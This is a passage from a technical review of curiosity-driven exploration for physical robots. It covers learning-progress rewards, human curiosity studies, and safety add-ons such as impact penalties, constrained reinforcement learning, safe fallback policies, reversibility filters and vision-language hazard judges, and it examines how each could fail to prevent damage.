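| Pathak and colleagues, Sawyer arm | Disagreement | Share of actions that touched an object | Only pushes and grasps on the table; a person replaced objects |
| Mendonca and colleagues, Franka arm | Disagreement about change, plus amount of change | Useful interactions; success at goals | A person reset fallen objects and stepped in for safety |
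| Frank and colleagues, iCub humanoid | Information gain | Coverage of poses and movements | MoBeE pushed the body away from its limits and collisions |
| Zheng and colleagues, soft arm | Disagreement with optimistic planning | Accuracy in reaching targets and following paths | Soft body; separate pressure controller |
| Hester and Stone, Nao humanoid | Disagreement plus novelty | Discovery of the button; success at later tasks | Seated position; two joints; small steps |
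| De Tinguy and colleagues, TurtleBot | Change in belief about the current situation | Share of the floor covered | Depth sensor cancelled collisions; separate system returned it to its charger |
| Römer and colleagues, Franka arm | Disagreement between policies, not used as a reward | Task success; detection of failures | A person demonstrated the uncertain cases |

None of these seven studies compares damage, contact force or emergency stops across rewards, so they cannot show whether a robot that explores by disagreement or information gain is safer than one that explores by prediction error. A lack of reported breakages is weak evidence of safety, because every study limited the robot's opportunities to break things.

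The iCub experiment comes closest to such a comparison, because all three agents worked under the same protective program. Only the curious agent concentrated on movements that ran into the cable limits. This suggests that rewarding information gain can increase a robot's exposure to hazards, although the other two agents used random and least-tried exploration rather than another curiosity reward.

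Successful exploration may also increase the risk of damage simply because the robot touches objects more often. The Sawyer arm touched objects about four times as often when it explored by disagreement as when it acted at random. If every touch carried the same risk, it would also do about four times as much damage per action. Pathak and colleagues did not measure how hard the arm touched objects, so their results don't show whether exploring by disagreement was more dangerous.

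Researchers could compare rewards directly without letting robots break, by running the same robot with each reward under one protective system and counting how often that system had to act. They could count MoBeE's deflections, the resets in the play kitchens or the TurtleBot's cancelled movements. These events are probably more common than breakages, which would make differences easier to detect. If one reward led to 40 independent interventions and another to 20 over the same number of actions, the gap would be about 2.6 times its standard error. If one led to two breakages and the other to one, the gap would be only about 0.6 times its standard error.

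## Robots that choose goals by learning progress

Developmental robotics models robot learning on the development of infants, who turn to new activities as they master old ones. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) tested learning progress on a physical robot. They wanted an alternative to prediction-error curiosity, partly because a robot rewarded for error might keep running fast into a wall. The robot could not predict how it would bounce, so the reward would not fade, and they warned that such behaviour could be dangerous.

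They also saw problems with one-step learning progress. A single before-and-after comparison depends too much on chance, and the method does not work for models that memorise each example immediately.

### Progress within a region

Averaging a robot's errors over time reduces the effect of chance, but the average can also fall just because the robot changes activities. Suppose its average squared error is 100 while it shakes a bunch of keys and 1 while it looks at a wall. If it puts down the keys and turns to the wall, its error falls by 99, although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for any fall in error could end up seeking out such switches.

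Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compare errors only between similar situations. Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works as follows:

1. Each time the robot acts, it stores its sensor readings, the action and the result. At first, all these experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region contains too many experiences, the robot splits it in two at some value of one sensor reading or action setting. It chooses the split that makes the results within each half as similar as possible.
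3. Each region has its own forward model and its own list of prediction errors.
4. The robot considers a number of possible actions and finds the region each one belongs to. It usually takes the action whose region has shown the most progress, but sometimes acts at random.

The progress in a region is

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

where t counts the robot's experiences in that region, ē(t) is the average of roughly the last 25 squared errors, and τ is typically 15. If the average error for pushing a block was 16 fifteen pushes ago and is 4 now, the progress is 12. The error model of Hou and colleagues also compares similar situations, but without dividing them into regions.

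These averages can still be very noisy. When the worn gripper lifts its smooth bottle, the measured progress typically swings by about 45 in either direction, depending on when the slips happen, even after the model has learned all it can. The swings average zero, but after a chance upswing, a robot that picks the region with the highest recent progress may go back to the bottle instead of pushing the block.

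Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with a two-wheeled robot that could make sounds. One range of sounds made a toy move at random, another made it stand still, and a third made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy.

After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the third range, where the distance was always close to zero. It then moved on to the still toy, whose distance depended on the robot's wheel settings, and rarely chose the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict its distance from the still toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. A robot that looked for large prediction errors learned more slowly because it spent its time on things it could not learn.

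### The AIBO playground

The physical robot was an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head, bite while crouching and bash with a leg, but could not walk. Five numbers controlled these movements, including the strength and angle of a bash. Its sensors detected whether an object was visible, in its mouth or swinging in front of it.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random actions and then went through several phases:

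- It mostly looked around.
- It bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions, without aiming at the toys.
- It looked around one of the toys, learning how the toy moved in and out of view.
- It repeatedly bit the toy it could bite, and later bashed the toy it could set swinging.

They ran the experiment several times on the real robot, and a run could take nearly a day. To collect statistics, they trained a model of the playground on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the method 200 times in that model. The simulated robot reached a phase of repeated successful biting in every run and a phase of repeated successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of runs, it followed the whole sequence from looking to well-aimed bites and bashes.

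The AIBO experiment did not compare learning progress with another reward or add a source of noise. People walking past could trigger the swing sensor, but nobody measured how this affected the robot. The researchers arranged the playground so that every object returned to rest before the next action, which made the effects of the robot's actions easier to learn and prevented any action from permanently moving a toy.

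### From predictions to goals

A robot that explores by choosing movements may learn many ways to do the same thing. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. In their method, the robot first chooses a goal, such as a point for its hand to reach, and then works out how to achieve it. The robot tracks competence progress, the change in how well it achieves its goals.

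For an arm, they measure competence as

C = −(final distance from the goal) / (starting distance from the goal)

A perfect attempt scores 0, and one that ends no closer than it began scores −1. The robot divides the possible goals into regions, as before, and calculates how interesting each region is from the last ζ attempts in it:

interest = |Σ C over the older half − Σ C over the newer half| / ζ

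If the robot's competence over 20 attempts averages −0.8 in the older half and −0.4 in the newer half, the interest is 0.2. The absolute value makes the robot equally interested if its competence falls by the same amount. Baranes and Oudeyer use it because competence may drop when the environment changes or a body part breaks, and the robot should then check whether it can recover the skill.

The robot typically chooses 70% of its goals from regions picked in proportion to how far their interest exceeds that of the least interesting region. Another 20% come from anywhere in the goal space, and the remaining 10% lie close to a particularly poor earlier attempt in an interesting region.

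Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, use success rates instead of distances. Their robot chooses between kinds of goal, such as pushing a cube or stacking two cubes. In 10% of its attempts, it tests itself without adding random variation to its actions. Its progress LPᵢ on the i-th kind of goal is the success rate in the latest tests minus the rate in the same number of tests before that. It chooses that kind of goal with probability

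pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ |LPⱼ|

where N is the number of kinds and ε is the share of purely random choices.

### An example with three goals

Suppose a robot has three goals, compares its success rates over two successive sets of 20 attempts, and makes 20% of its choices at random. The figures are invented.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate | Absolute progress | Chance of being chosen |
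|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button (mastered) | 95% | 95% | 0 | 6.7% |
| Stack two blocks (improving) | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 86.7% |
| Open a locked drawer (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6.7% |

The robot would spend about 260 of 300 attempts on stacking and 20 on each of the other goals. The random choices let it notice if somebody unlocks the drawer or it forgets how to press the button.

A goal that the robot reaches only by chance is harder to handle than an impossible one. Suppose the robot also has the goal of making a tossed coin land heads. Its true success rate is always 50%, but the rates in two sets of 20 tosses differ by about 13 percentage points on average. The formula counts that difference as progress whether the rate rises or falls, so the robot spends about a quarter of its attempts on the coin while it is learning to stack. Once it has mastered stacking, it may spend most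 of its attempts on the coin.

Sets of 200 attempts reduce the average difference to about 4 points, but the robot then needs ten times as many attempts to notice real progress. A robot that follows competence progress therefore ignores impossible goals more reliably than goals with random outcomes.

### Arms, legs and a fishing rod

Baranes and Oudeyer ran most of their tests in simulation. In one, an arm with 15 joints could choose goals in an area more than nine times as large as the area it could reach. At first it chose goals near its resting position. Then, for a time, almost all its goals were out of reach. Afterwards it spent most of its time on reachable ones.

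The absolute value caused the middle phase. Some large regions were mostly unreachable but included a small reachable edge, where the arm had already done well. As the arm tried other points in these regions, its average competence there fell, and the fall made the regions interesting.

Despite this detour, the simulated arm learned to reach test points more accurately than arms that chose goals or movements at random. The method worked well in spaces up to 100 times as large as the reachable area, but did worse than random movement in spaces at least 400 times as large. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still needs to set at least rough limits on the goals.

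A simulated four-legged robot used the method to learn to move and turn in different directions. In 10,000 trials, it covered almost twice as much distance forwards and backwards as robots using the other methods, and up to three times as much sideways. A simulated arm using the method learned to cast a fishing line more accurately than one that chose movements at random.

The only hardware test used an arm with eight joints and cheap motors, whose movements had an average error of 20%. A camera above the arm covered more than three times the area the arm could reach. After 57 goals, the robot chose goals mainly within the reachable area, and it continued to do so for the rest of its 10,000 small movements. This suggests that the method can work despite noisy motors, but Baranes and Oudeyer describe only one run and did not compare the method with another on the same arm.

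### Impossible goals and a faulty sensor

Colas and colleagues tested CURIOUS only in simulation, with an arm and two cubes on a table. The arm could learn to reach a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack it on the other cube. They compared ten runs of CURIOUS with ten runs of an otherwise identical agent that chose kinds of goal at random.

One experiment included four or seven impossible kinds of goal, such as pushing randomly moving cubes that were out of the arm's reach. As more of these were added, both agents learned more slowly, but CURIOUS's advantage grew. The cubes' random movement also added noise to the agents' observations. Because the arm could not influence these cubes, the experiment mainly tests whether CURIOUS stops choosing goals it cannot achieve. It is a weaker test of how CURIOUS handles goals like the coin, which often succeed by chance.

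In another experiment, the researchers waited until the arm had learned to push one cube, then shifted its perception of that cube. CURIOUS detected the drop in its success rate and practised that skill more. It regained 95% of its previous performance after 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for the agent that chose at random. At ten seconds per attempt, a physical arm would take about five days to make 43,000 attempts.

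### How people choose what to learn

Human development inspired the theory, so researchers have also tested whether people follow learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people a game in which they guessed what cartoon monsters liked to eat. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random tastes that nobody could learn.

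After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 guesses with families of their choice. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a test at the end and let the other choose freely. The table shows how the groups divided their guesses.

| Monster family | Told to prepare for a test | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second-easiest rule | 19.3% | 21.4% |
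| Hardest rule | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random tastes | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Participants who were trying to learn still spent more time on the random family than on any other. But more of them had mastered all three rules by the end (88 of 196, compared with 52 of 186 in the other group). In both groups, people who preferred moderate challenge tended to learn the most.

Ten and colleagues then compared mathematical models of the participants' choices. Models that included learning progress fitted best, although people also considered how often they were right. Poli, Meyer, Mars and colleagues (2022) used a different task and found that people were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*).

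These studies support learning progress as one influence on human curiosity, but they do not establish which formula a robot should use. *The Curious U*, a paper on theories of curiosity, notes that researchers have measured progress in several ways and that progress is an optimal guide only under specific assumptions.

### Goals written in language

A household robot might have thousands of possible goals, too many to repeatedly test how often it succeeds at each one. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate these success rates. The model takes a description of the goal and the starting situation as input, and a small network attached to it predicts the probability of success. Training on the agent's recent successes and failures changes the predictions for the goals it tried and for goals with similar meanings. Learning progress on a goal is the absolute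 difference between the current prediction and the prediction of an older copy of the predictor.

MAGELLAN was tested in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where an agent picks up objects, grows plants and feeds them to animals. In the main experiment, the agent had 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, for example because there was no water to grow the plants. Only 0.1% of all goals involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. The agent made 500,000 attempts in each of eight runs.

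MAGELLAN was the only method to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category without expert help. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. Another method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but researchers had sorted its goals into categories and put all the impossible ones in a separate group. For new goals, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately.

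Little-Zoo contains no randomness, so the experiment tests whether MAGELLAN avoids impossible goals but not whether it avoids noise. The researchers, not the language model, supplied the goals, and the experiment did not involve a robot. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the findings to real-world learning. They cite earlier work, however, in which physical robots that chose goals by learning progress acquired skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours.

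### How following progress could cause harm

None of these studies compared how much damage robots did under different rewards, so the dangers described here are inferences from the formulas and the behaviour the researchers reported.

A single irreversible event usually produces little measurable competence progress. If a robot knocks over the only vase in a room, it cannot try again, so it never has two success rates to compare. Rewarding progress therefore gives the robot little reason to seek out such events, but no reason to avoid them either. Nor do these systems look far enough ahead to avoid them, because Oudeyer and colleagues' robot considered only the progress it expected from its next action, and CURIOUS chooses goals by their recent progress.

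With the region-based formula, an accident can later look like progress. Suppose a glass unexpectedly falls 75 cm while a robot is pushing objects along a shelf. The squared error is 5,625, which adds about 225 to an average over 25 errors. For the next 15 pushes in that region, measured progress is about 225 lower. About 25 pushes after the accident, the error drops out of the recent average but remains in the older one, so measured progress is about 225 higher for another 15 pushes. The robot may then prefer the shelf only because nothing has fallen recently.

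A harmful skill that the robot can practise repeatedly may earn far more reward than a single accident. If its success rate at hitting cups with a ball rises from 30% to 60%, that goal is as attractive as stacking blocks. The AIBO learned to bite and bash, which was harmless with toys on a play mat, but the same reward could teach a stronger robot to bash things that break. Interest should fade once the robot masters the skill, although random choices would still make it practise occasionally. In the example with three goals, each goal gets at least 67 of every 1,000 attempts, however dangerous it is.

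The robot also has to try a goal before it can measure its progress. If it compares two sets of 20 attempts, its first full comparison takes 40 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has about a 33% chance of being destroyed before it completes that comparison. MAGELLAN can estimate progress on an untried goal from similar goals, but similarity in meaning is a poor guide to safety. For example, it might predict that a robot getting better at cutting string would also make progress at cutting a power cable.

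Unreachable goals could be a particular problem for physical robots. The simulated arm lost only time trying to reach them, but a real arm might strain its joints or press against obstacles. Baranes and Oudeyer's method can abandon an attempt when the arm stops getting closer to the goal. They introduced this feature to save time in large spaces. It might also limit the strain on a real robot, though only after the arm has met the obstacle.

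Counting falls in competence as progress can also lead a robot to damage itself. Suppose the finger that presses the button begins to wear out, and its success rate drops from 95% to 65%. The absolute progress is 0.30, the same as for stacking, so the button's share of the robot's attempts rises from 6.7% to 46.7%. If this extra practice wears the finger down further, the success rate keeps falling and the robot keeps practising. It stops favouring the button only when the rate stops changing, which may not happen until the finger has broken and the rate stays at zero.

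Practice helped in the CURIOUS experiment because the arm could adapt to a sensor with a constant error, but practice cannot repair a worn finger. The robot cannot tell from the success rate alone which kind of problem it has. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that learning progress without absolute values may lead to worse exploration. If the robot counted only improvements, the worn finger's share would stay at 6.7%, but so would the share of a skill it had forgotten.

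## Safety terms added to exploration on physical robots

Curiosity rewards don't penalize harm, so a designer who wants a robot to explore carefully has to add a safeguard. On the iCub, a separate protective program pushed the arm away from its limits without changing the agent's reward. Other researchers have changed what the robot tries to do by adding a penalty, a limit, a safe policy to fall back on, or a preference for actions it can undo.

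### A penalty for hard contact

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a penalty on the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose tendons wear out with rough use. They defined an impact as the increase in force at a fingertip from one time step to the next:

m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

where f is the force. The penalty for each fingertip is

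penalty = −(1 − a(m)) × m, with a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The "acceptability" a(m) is close to 1 for light touches and close to 0 for heavy ones. An impact of 1 newton (N), about the weight of a small apple, carries a penalty of 0.12. The penalty is 1 at 2 N and almost 5 at 5 N.

The hand's task was to press a block with more than 5 N, for a reward of 1. In simulation, it learned this quickly without the penalty, but it hit the block hard. With the penalty, it stopped touching anything. A sudden press incurs a penalty of almost 5, so the hand's first successes lower its total reward. Raising the force in five steps of 1 N would reduce the penalty to about 0.6, less than the reward, but a hand that avoids all contact never discovers this.

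Huang and colleagues used curiosity to bring the hand back into contact with the block. They compared two kinds of surprise, each based on an ensemble of five networks:

- Dynamics surprise measures how improbable the hand's next joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings were.
- Penalty surprise measures how improbable the penalty was. The hand can earn it only when there is a penalty, so it has to touch something.

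For penalty surprise, they combined the surprise and the penalty as follows:

reward = a′ × surprise + (1 − a′) × penalty

Here a′, the acceptability of the penalty, again falls from 1 to 0 as the penalty grows. With the settings for the real hand, a surprise of 2 and a penalty of −0.5 give a reward of about +1.7, while the same surprise with a penalty of −5 gives about −5. The reward therefore encourages the hand to explore light contacts that it cannot yet predict, but not heavy ones.

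Without a task, a simulated hand rewarded only for dynamics surprise typically reached impacts of 5 to 15 N in each attempt. Adding the penalty brought these below 5 N, whether the hand was rewarded for dynamics surprise or penalty surprise. But with dynamics surprise the hand mostly tried unusual finger positions and seldom touched the block, whereas with penalty surprise it touched the block often and gently. The hand rewarded for penalty surprise then learned the pressing task about as fast as a hand with no penalty. Dynamics surprise and the inverse-dynamics method of 2017 both failed at this task.

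In a second task, an impact above 3 N "broke" the block and ended the attempt with a negative reward. A simulated hand trained only on the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided the block. The impact penalty helped because it distinguished a light touch from a moderate one before anything broke.

On the real hand, Huang and colleagues ran each method three times for 25,000 training steps. The hand pressed a foam block attached to a force sensor, and a force above 3 N again counted as "breaking". Only agents using penalty surprise learned both tasks effectively. They also pressed more gently than agents trained on the task reward alone. Agents using the inverse-dynamics method sometimes hit the block, often with impacts above 5 N, but did not learn to press it consistently.

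Penalty surprise is a form of prediction error, so random noise should be able to keep it high, as it does with other prediction-error rewards. If a finger taps an object and the force varies at random, the hand could keep receiving a surprise reward for light taps indefinitely. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

The definition of impact also misses damage from gradually increasing force. Suppose the hand squeezes an object with a force that rises by 0.5 N per step until it reaches 20 N. At 20 steps per second, this takes two seconds and the total penalty is about 0.95, less than for a single 2 N tap. The hand could crush a ripe peach this way almost without penalty. Huang and colleagues suggest that the same approach could penalise total force, but the designer would have to think of that in advance. A large enough task reward would also outweigh the penalty for a heavy blow.

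### A limit that every model must respect

A safety constraint avoids this last problem because no amount of reward can justify exceeding the limit. ActSafe combined such a constraint with pessimism in simulation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, SBSRL, on a remote-controlled race car.

The car had to reach a target behind some tyres. Its cost was the kinetic energy it lost when it hit them, which a motion-capture system measured. The limit was 15 per episode, so the car could brush against a tyre but not crash into one.

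Before each episode, SBSRL looks for a policy that solves

maximise J_reward(π, average model)

subject to J_cost(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every model m, and J_uncertainty(π, average model) ≥ u

J is an expected total over the episode, π is the policy, d is the cost limit, Δ is a safety margin and u is the minimum uncertainty the policy must encounter. The first condition is pessimistic, like ActSafe's, because SBSRL rejects a route if even one sampled model predicts too high a cost.

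The second condition replaces a curiosity bonus. With a bonus, more uncertainty always earns more reward, and the designer has to weight the bonus against the task. SBSRL requires only enough uncertainty to keep learning. If the best safe route is already informative enough, the car takes it. If no safe route is informative enough, the algorithm drops the uncertainty requirement and optimizes for the task.

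Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL stays within the limit with high probability, under assumptions similar to ActSafe's. The proof uses a Gaussian process and requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. If each sample had a 1% chance of being close enough, the algorithm would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of including one. The simulated pendulum and cart-pole tests used 30 samples. The car's controller had 45 inputs, too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily, so Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

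The car first needed 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy. It then practised for 75 episodes in each of three runs, earning more reward than the original policy and staying within the cost limit throughout. A version that started from the same data but checked only the average predicted cost had higher costs during training, which agrees with the simulated results for ActSafe without pessimism.

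The costs are averages over the three runs, so a single run could have exceeded the limit even if the average did not. Even if all 225 episodes were safe, the evidence would be limited, because with a true violation rate of 1.3% per episode, 225 episodes would still contain no violations about one time in twenty.

Vignola and colleagues did not run the car without a safety constraint, so the experiment does not show how much the constraint slowed learning. In simulation, SBSRL performed about as well as the version that checked only average costs. On the pendulum, it learned faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. Using more than five networks kept a simulated cart-pole further from the limit but slightly reduced its performance.

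### Falling back on a safe policy

Vignola and colleagues borrowed their race-car set-up from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). That paper's method, SOOPER, always keeps a safe policy available. The car explores with a new policy and switches to the safe one before it is likely to exceed the cost limit.

Ignoring discounting, the car makes the following calculation before each action:

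expected total = cost so far + predicted cost of this action and of following the safe policy afterwards + λ × model uncertainty

If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. For example, suppose the limit is 15 and the car's cost so far is 4. If the action and the return to safe driving would add 7, and the allowance for uncertainty is 5, the total is 16, so the car does not take the action. The car defers to the safe policy as it would to a mentor, but the safe policy is a stored program that can respond within a sixtieth of a second.

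The new policy also learns to avoid situations where the safe policy would take over. It trains inside a learned world model, where each simulated episode ends as soon as a takeover would occur. The new policy receives only a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would have earned from there. In simulated tests, the safe policy stepped in less and less often as training went on. Without these early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs.

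Unlike SBSRL, SOOPER adds a bonus for ensemble disagreement to the task reward, so its experiments on a real car test a curiosity reward and a safety constraint together. Wendl and colleagues first ran the car five times with a safe policy from a physics simulator. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as that policy, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In five more runs, the safe policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

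Neither experiment included a car that explored without the fallback, so the number of collisions it prevented is unknown, as is its effect on learning speed. The simulations give some idea of the trade-offs:

- Greater pessimism made violations less likely, while less pessimism led to higher performance.
- With too small a curiosity bonus, the agent did not discover enough new safe behaviour. With too large a bonus, it spent too long exploring.
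- A fallback that simply braked also kept a simulated robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback that already knew a similar task.

Wendl and colleagues also disturbed the simulated robots' actions at random, by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The robots stayed within their limits and performed as well as before, so the safety check can tolerate some noise. The experiment does not show whether the curiosity bonus ignores noise, because the disturbance affected every action and the robots could not seek it out.

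Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL and SOOPER directly on five other simulated tasks, with 25 runs of each task. SBSRL stayed within the limits and earned more reward than SOOPER. The two papers share several authors, and the comparison has not been repeated on the car.

Both methods depend on a good description of harm. In Wendl and colleagues' experiments, the car incurred a cost only when it left the permitted area or came near one of three tyres, whose positions the designers had entered. If a cat walked into the arena, hitting it would incur no cost. The safe policy might not avoid the cat either, because nobody had designed or tested it to do so.

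The fallback must also be safe under every model the robot considers plausible. A policy that was safe on a dry floor may not be safe on a wet one, where the tyres have less grip. Like ActSafe, both methods limit only the expected cost of an episode. Both also assume that the robot can start again after each episode, though with a real car someone may have to move it back to its starting position.

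### Actions a robot can undo

A designer can tell a robot to avoid actions it cannot undo instead of listing every kind of harm. Gavšin's 2011 thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, develops this idea both as a reward and as a filter.

For the reward, the robot carries out an action, then the opposite action, and compares its sensor readings from before and after:

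r = ε − distance(first reading, last reading)

where ε is the largest difference that still counts as a successful return. Suppose a robot is 8 units from a wall and tries to move forward 10. It hits the wall after 8, then moves back 10, and ends up 10 units away. If ε is 0.5, the reward is 0.5 − 2, or −1.5. If the robot had started 12 units from the wall, it would have returned to the same place and earned +0.5. The reward thus discourages collisions even though nobody has defined a collision.

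Gavšin and colleagues tested this with a small Khepera robot in cardboard boxes and with a larger wheeled robot, the Scitos G5. The robots moved mostly at random while a program used their past rewards to predict which actions would cause a collision. After 3,900 actions in simulation, 70 to 90% of the predictions were correct, only about 5 to 10% lower than for a program that received an explicit signal after each collision. On a real Scitos, the program started with experience from the simulator and predicted 65 to 70% of outcomes correctly at first and about 80% later.

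These results show that reversibility contains useful information about collisions, but they don't measure how many collisions a robot would avoid by acting on the reward. The robot also has to collide with something, in reality or in a simulator, before it can learn that the collision was irreversible.

Before acting, the robot simulates the proposed action and searches for a sequence of actions that would restore the original situation. If it finds one at an acceptable cost, it may act, and it then carries out the sequence to undo the effect. Otherwise the filter blocks the action.

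Gavšin tested the filter on a real Scitos in a 5 by 4 metre area with one movable round object. The robot had to cover the floor in straight lines, like a vacuum cleaner. The table compares three rules, each with five runs in the real room and five in a simulated copy.

| Rule | Parts of the floor covered | Object's final position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every action | 80 of 80 | 1.5 to 1.9 m from the start, on average | Fastest |
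| Never move the object | 76 to 79 of 80 | Almost unchanged | At least 50% slower |
| Move the object only if the robot can put it back | 80 of 80 | Very close to the start | 3 to 10% slower |

With the third rule, the robot pushed the object aside, drove around it and pushed it back. It could cover the whole floor because the filter, unlike a ban on contact, allowed harmless pushes. The filter would also block a push into a corner, since the robot could not get behind the object to push it out. However, the robot followed a fixed route and had no curiosity reward, so the experiment does not test whether the filter would restrain a robot looking for unfamiliar events.

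To prepare the filter, the robot first collected data on how six actions moved it and the object. A computer then spent about four hours searching for ways to undo each action with the object in different positions. A cluttered kitchen would involve far more combinations of actions and positions.

The robot also judges whether an action has been undone only from what it records, which in this test was the object's position. If the object had been a full vase, the robot could have spilled the water, pushed the vase back and treated the action as undone. Similarly, returning an arm to where it started does not undo an injury it caused by hitting someone.

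The rule can also block actions that people want, such as vacuuming up dirt, which is irreversible. Gavšin therefore lets designers add rules that override the filter, and notes that a robot guided only by reversibility would usually do nothing.

A reward for reversibility also differs from the three alternatives to prediction-error curiosity because it would tend to make a robot avoid noise rather than ignore it, as AMA does when it subtracts twice the predicted noise. Rolling a die again rarely restores the number it showed before, so the robot would tend to avoid dice, although they are harmless. The same tendency could also keep it away from a dangerous object such as a spinning knife.

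### Vision-language models as judges of danger

A vision-language model, which learns from images and text, may recognise a hazard the designer forgot to list. In principle, a robot could show the model its next action and let the model veto it. Two systems tested on real robot arms use related ideas.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a vision-language model to reward a robot for progress towards its task. The model can also detect when the robot is losing progress or has stalled. Across four manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 real-world attempts. Learning was more efficient when a person guided the exploration. But progress is different from safety, since an arm that carries a cup to the right shelf is making progress even if it knocks over a vase on the way.

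*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a learned video simulator, where it evaluates the reward and safety cost of a robot's actions. On a real Franka arm, the method had the highest average rates of task success and safe success across five tasks. On a simulated benchmark, it raised safe success by 8.25 percentage points over the strongest alternative. In a setting it had not trained on, it was only competitive with the strongest method without a world model.

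Practising in a video simulator prevents real damage during training, but the robot can learn to avoid damage only if the simulator predicts it correctly. If the simulator's training videos contain no breaking glass, it may show a dropped glass landing intact, and the robot would then learn that dropping glasses is safe.

Vision-language models can also guide exploration, as in *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (2025). A verification step before the robot acts could block harmful plans, but only if it checks for harm. A plan to put a metal bowl in a microwave may pass a check that covers only feasibility.

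Other work from 2026 suggests caution about using vision-language models to score danger. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) argues that the safety score from a frozen vision-language model measures its "caption bank", the collection of written descriptions used for comparison. If so, the designer still has to list the hazards in words. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that safety improved even though the signals did not anticipate danger. A signal that responds only after something has gone wrong may help a robot avoid the next accident, but it cannot veto the action that causes the first one.

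### An unlisted hazard

Suppose an exploring arm finds a full cup of hot tea beside a laptop, and its designers never considered spills. A slow push near the rim could tip the cup over without a hard impact. The table shows what each method requires in advance and what would probably happen.

| Method | What the designer must specify | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for impacts (Huang and colleagues) | Force sensors and a scale of acceptable impacts | The arm may tip the cup, because a slow push costs almost nothing |
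| Limit under every model (Vignola and colleagues) | A measurable cost, a limit, and data from earlier behaviour to calibrate the models | The arm may tip the cup if the cost counts only collisions |
| Safe fallback policy (Wendl and colleagues) | A measurable cost, a limit and a safe starting policy | The fallback takes over only if the arm expects a cost that the designer included |
| Undo filter (Gavšin) | A measure of return, a threshold and a way to simulate actions | The filter allows the push if it tracks only the cup and the arm can stand it up again |
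| Vision-language veto | A model, a description of danger and a threshold for intervening | The model may recognise the danger, but this depends on its training and the description |

Combining the first four methods might not protect the laptop, because all four could miss the spill if nobody has told the robot to measure it. A designer could add a liquid sensor or include the laptop's state in what the robot must be able to restore. Until then, a robot rewarded for disagreement or information gain may have a strong incentive to push the cup, since it has never observed what happens when tea spills.
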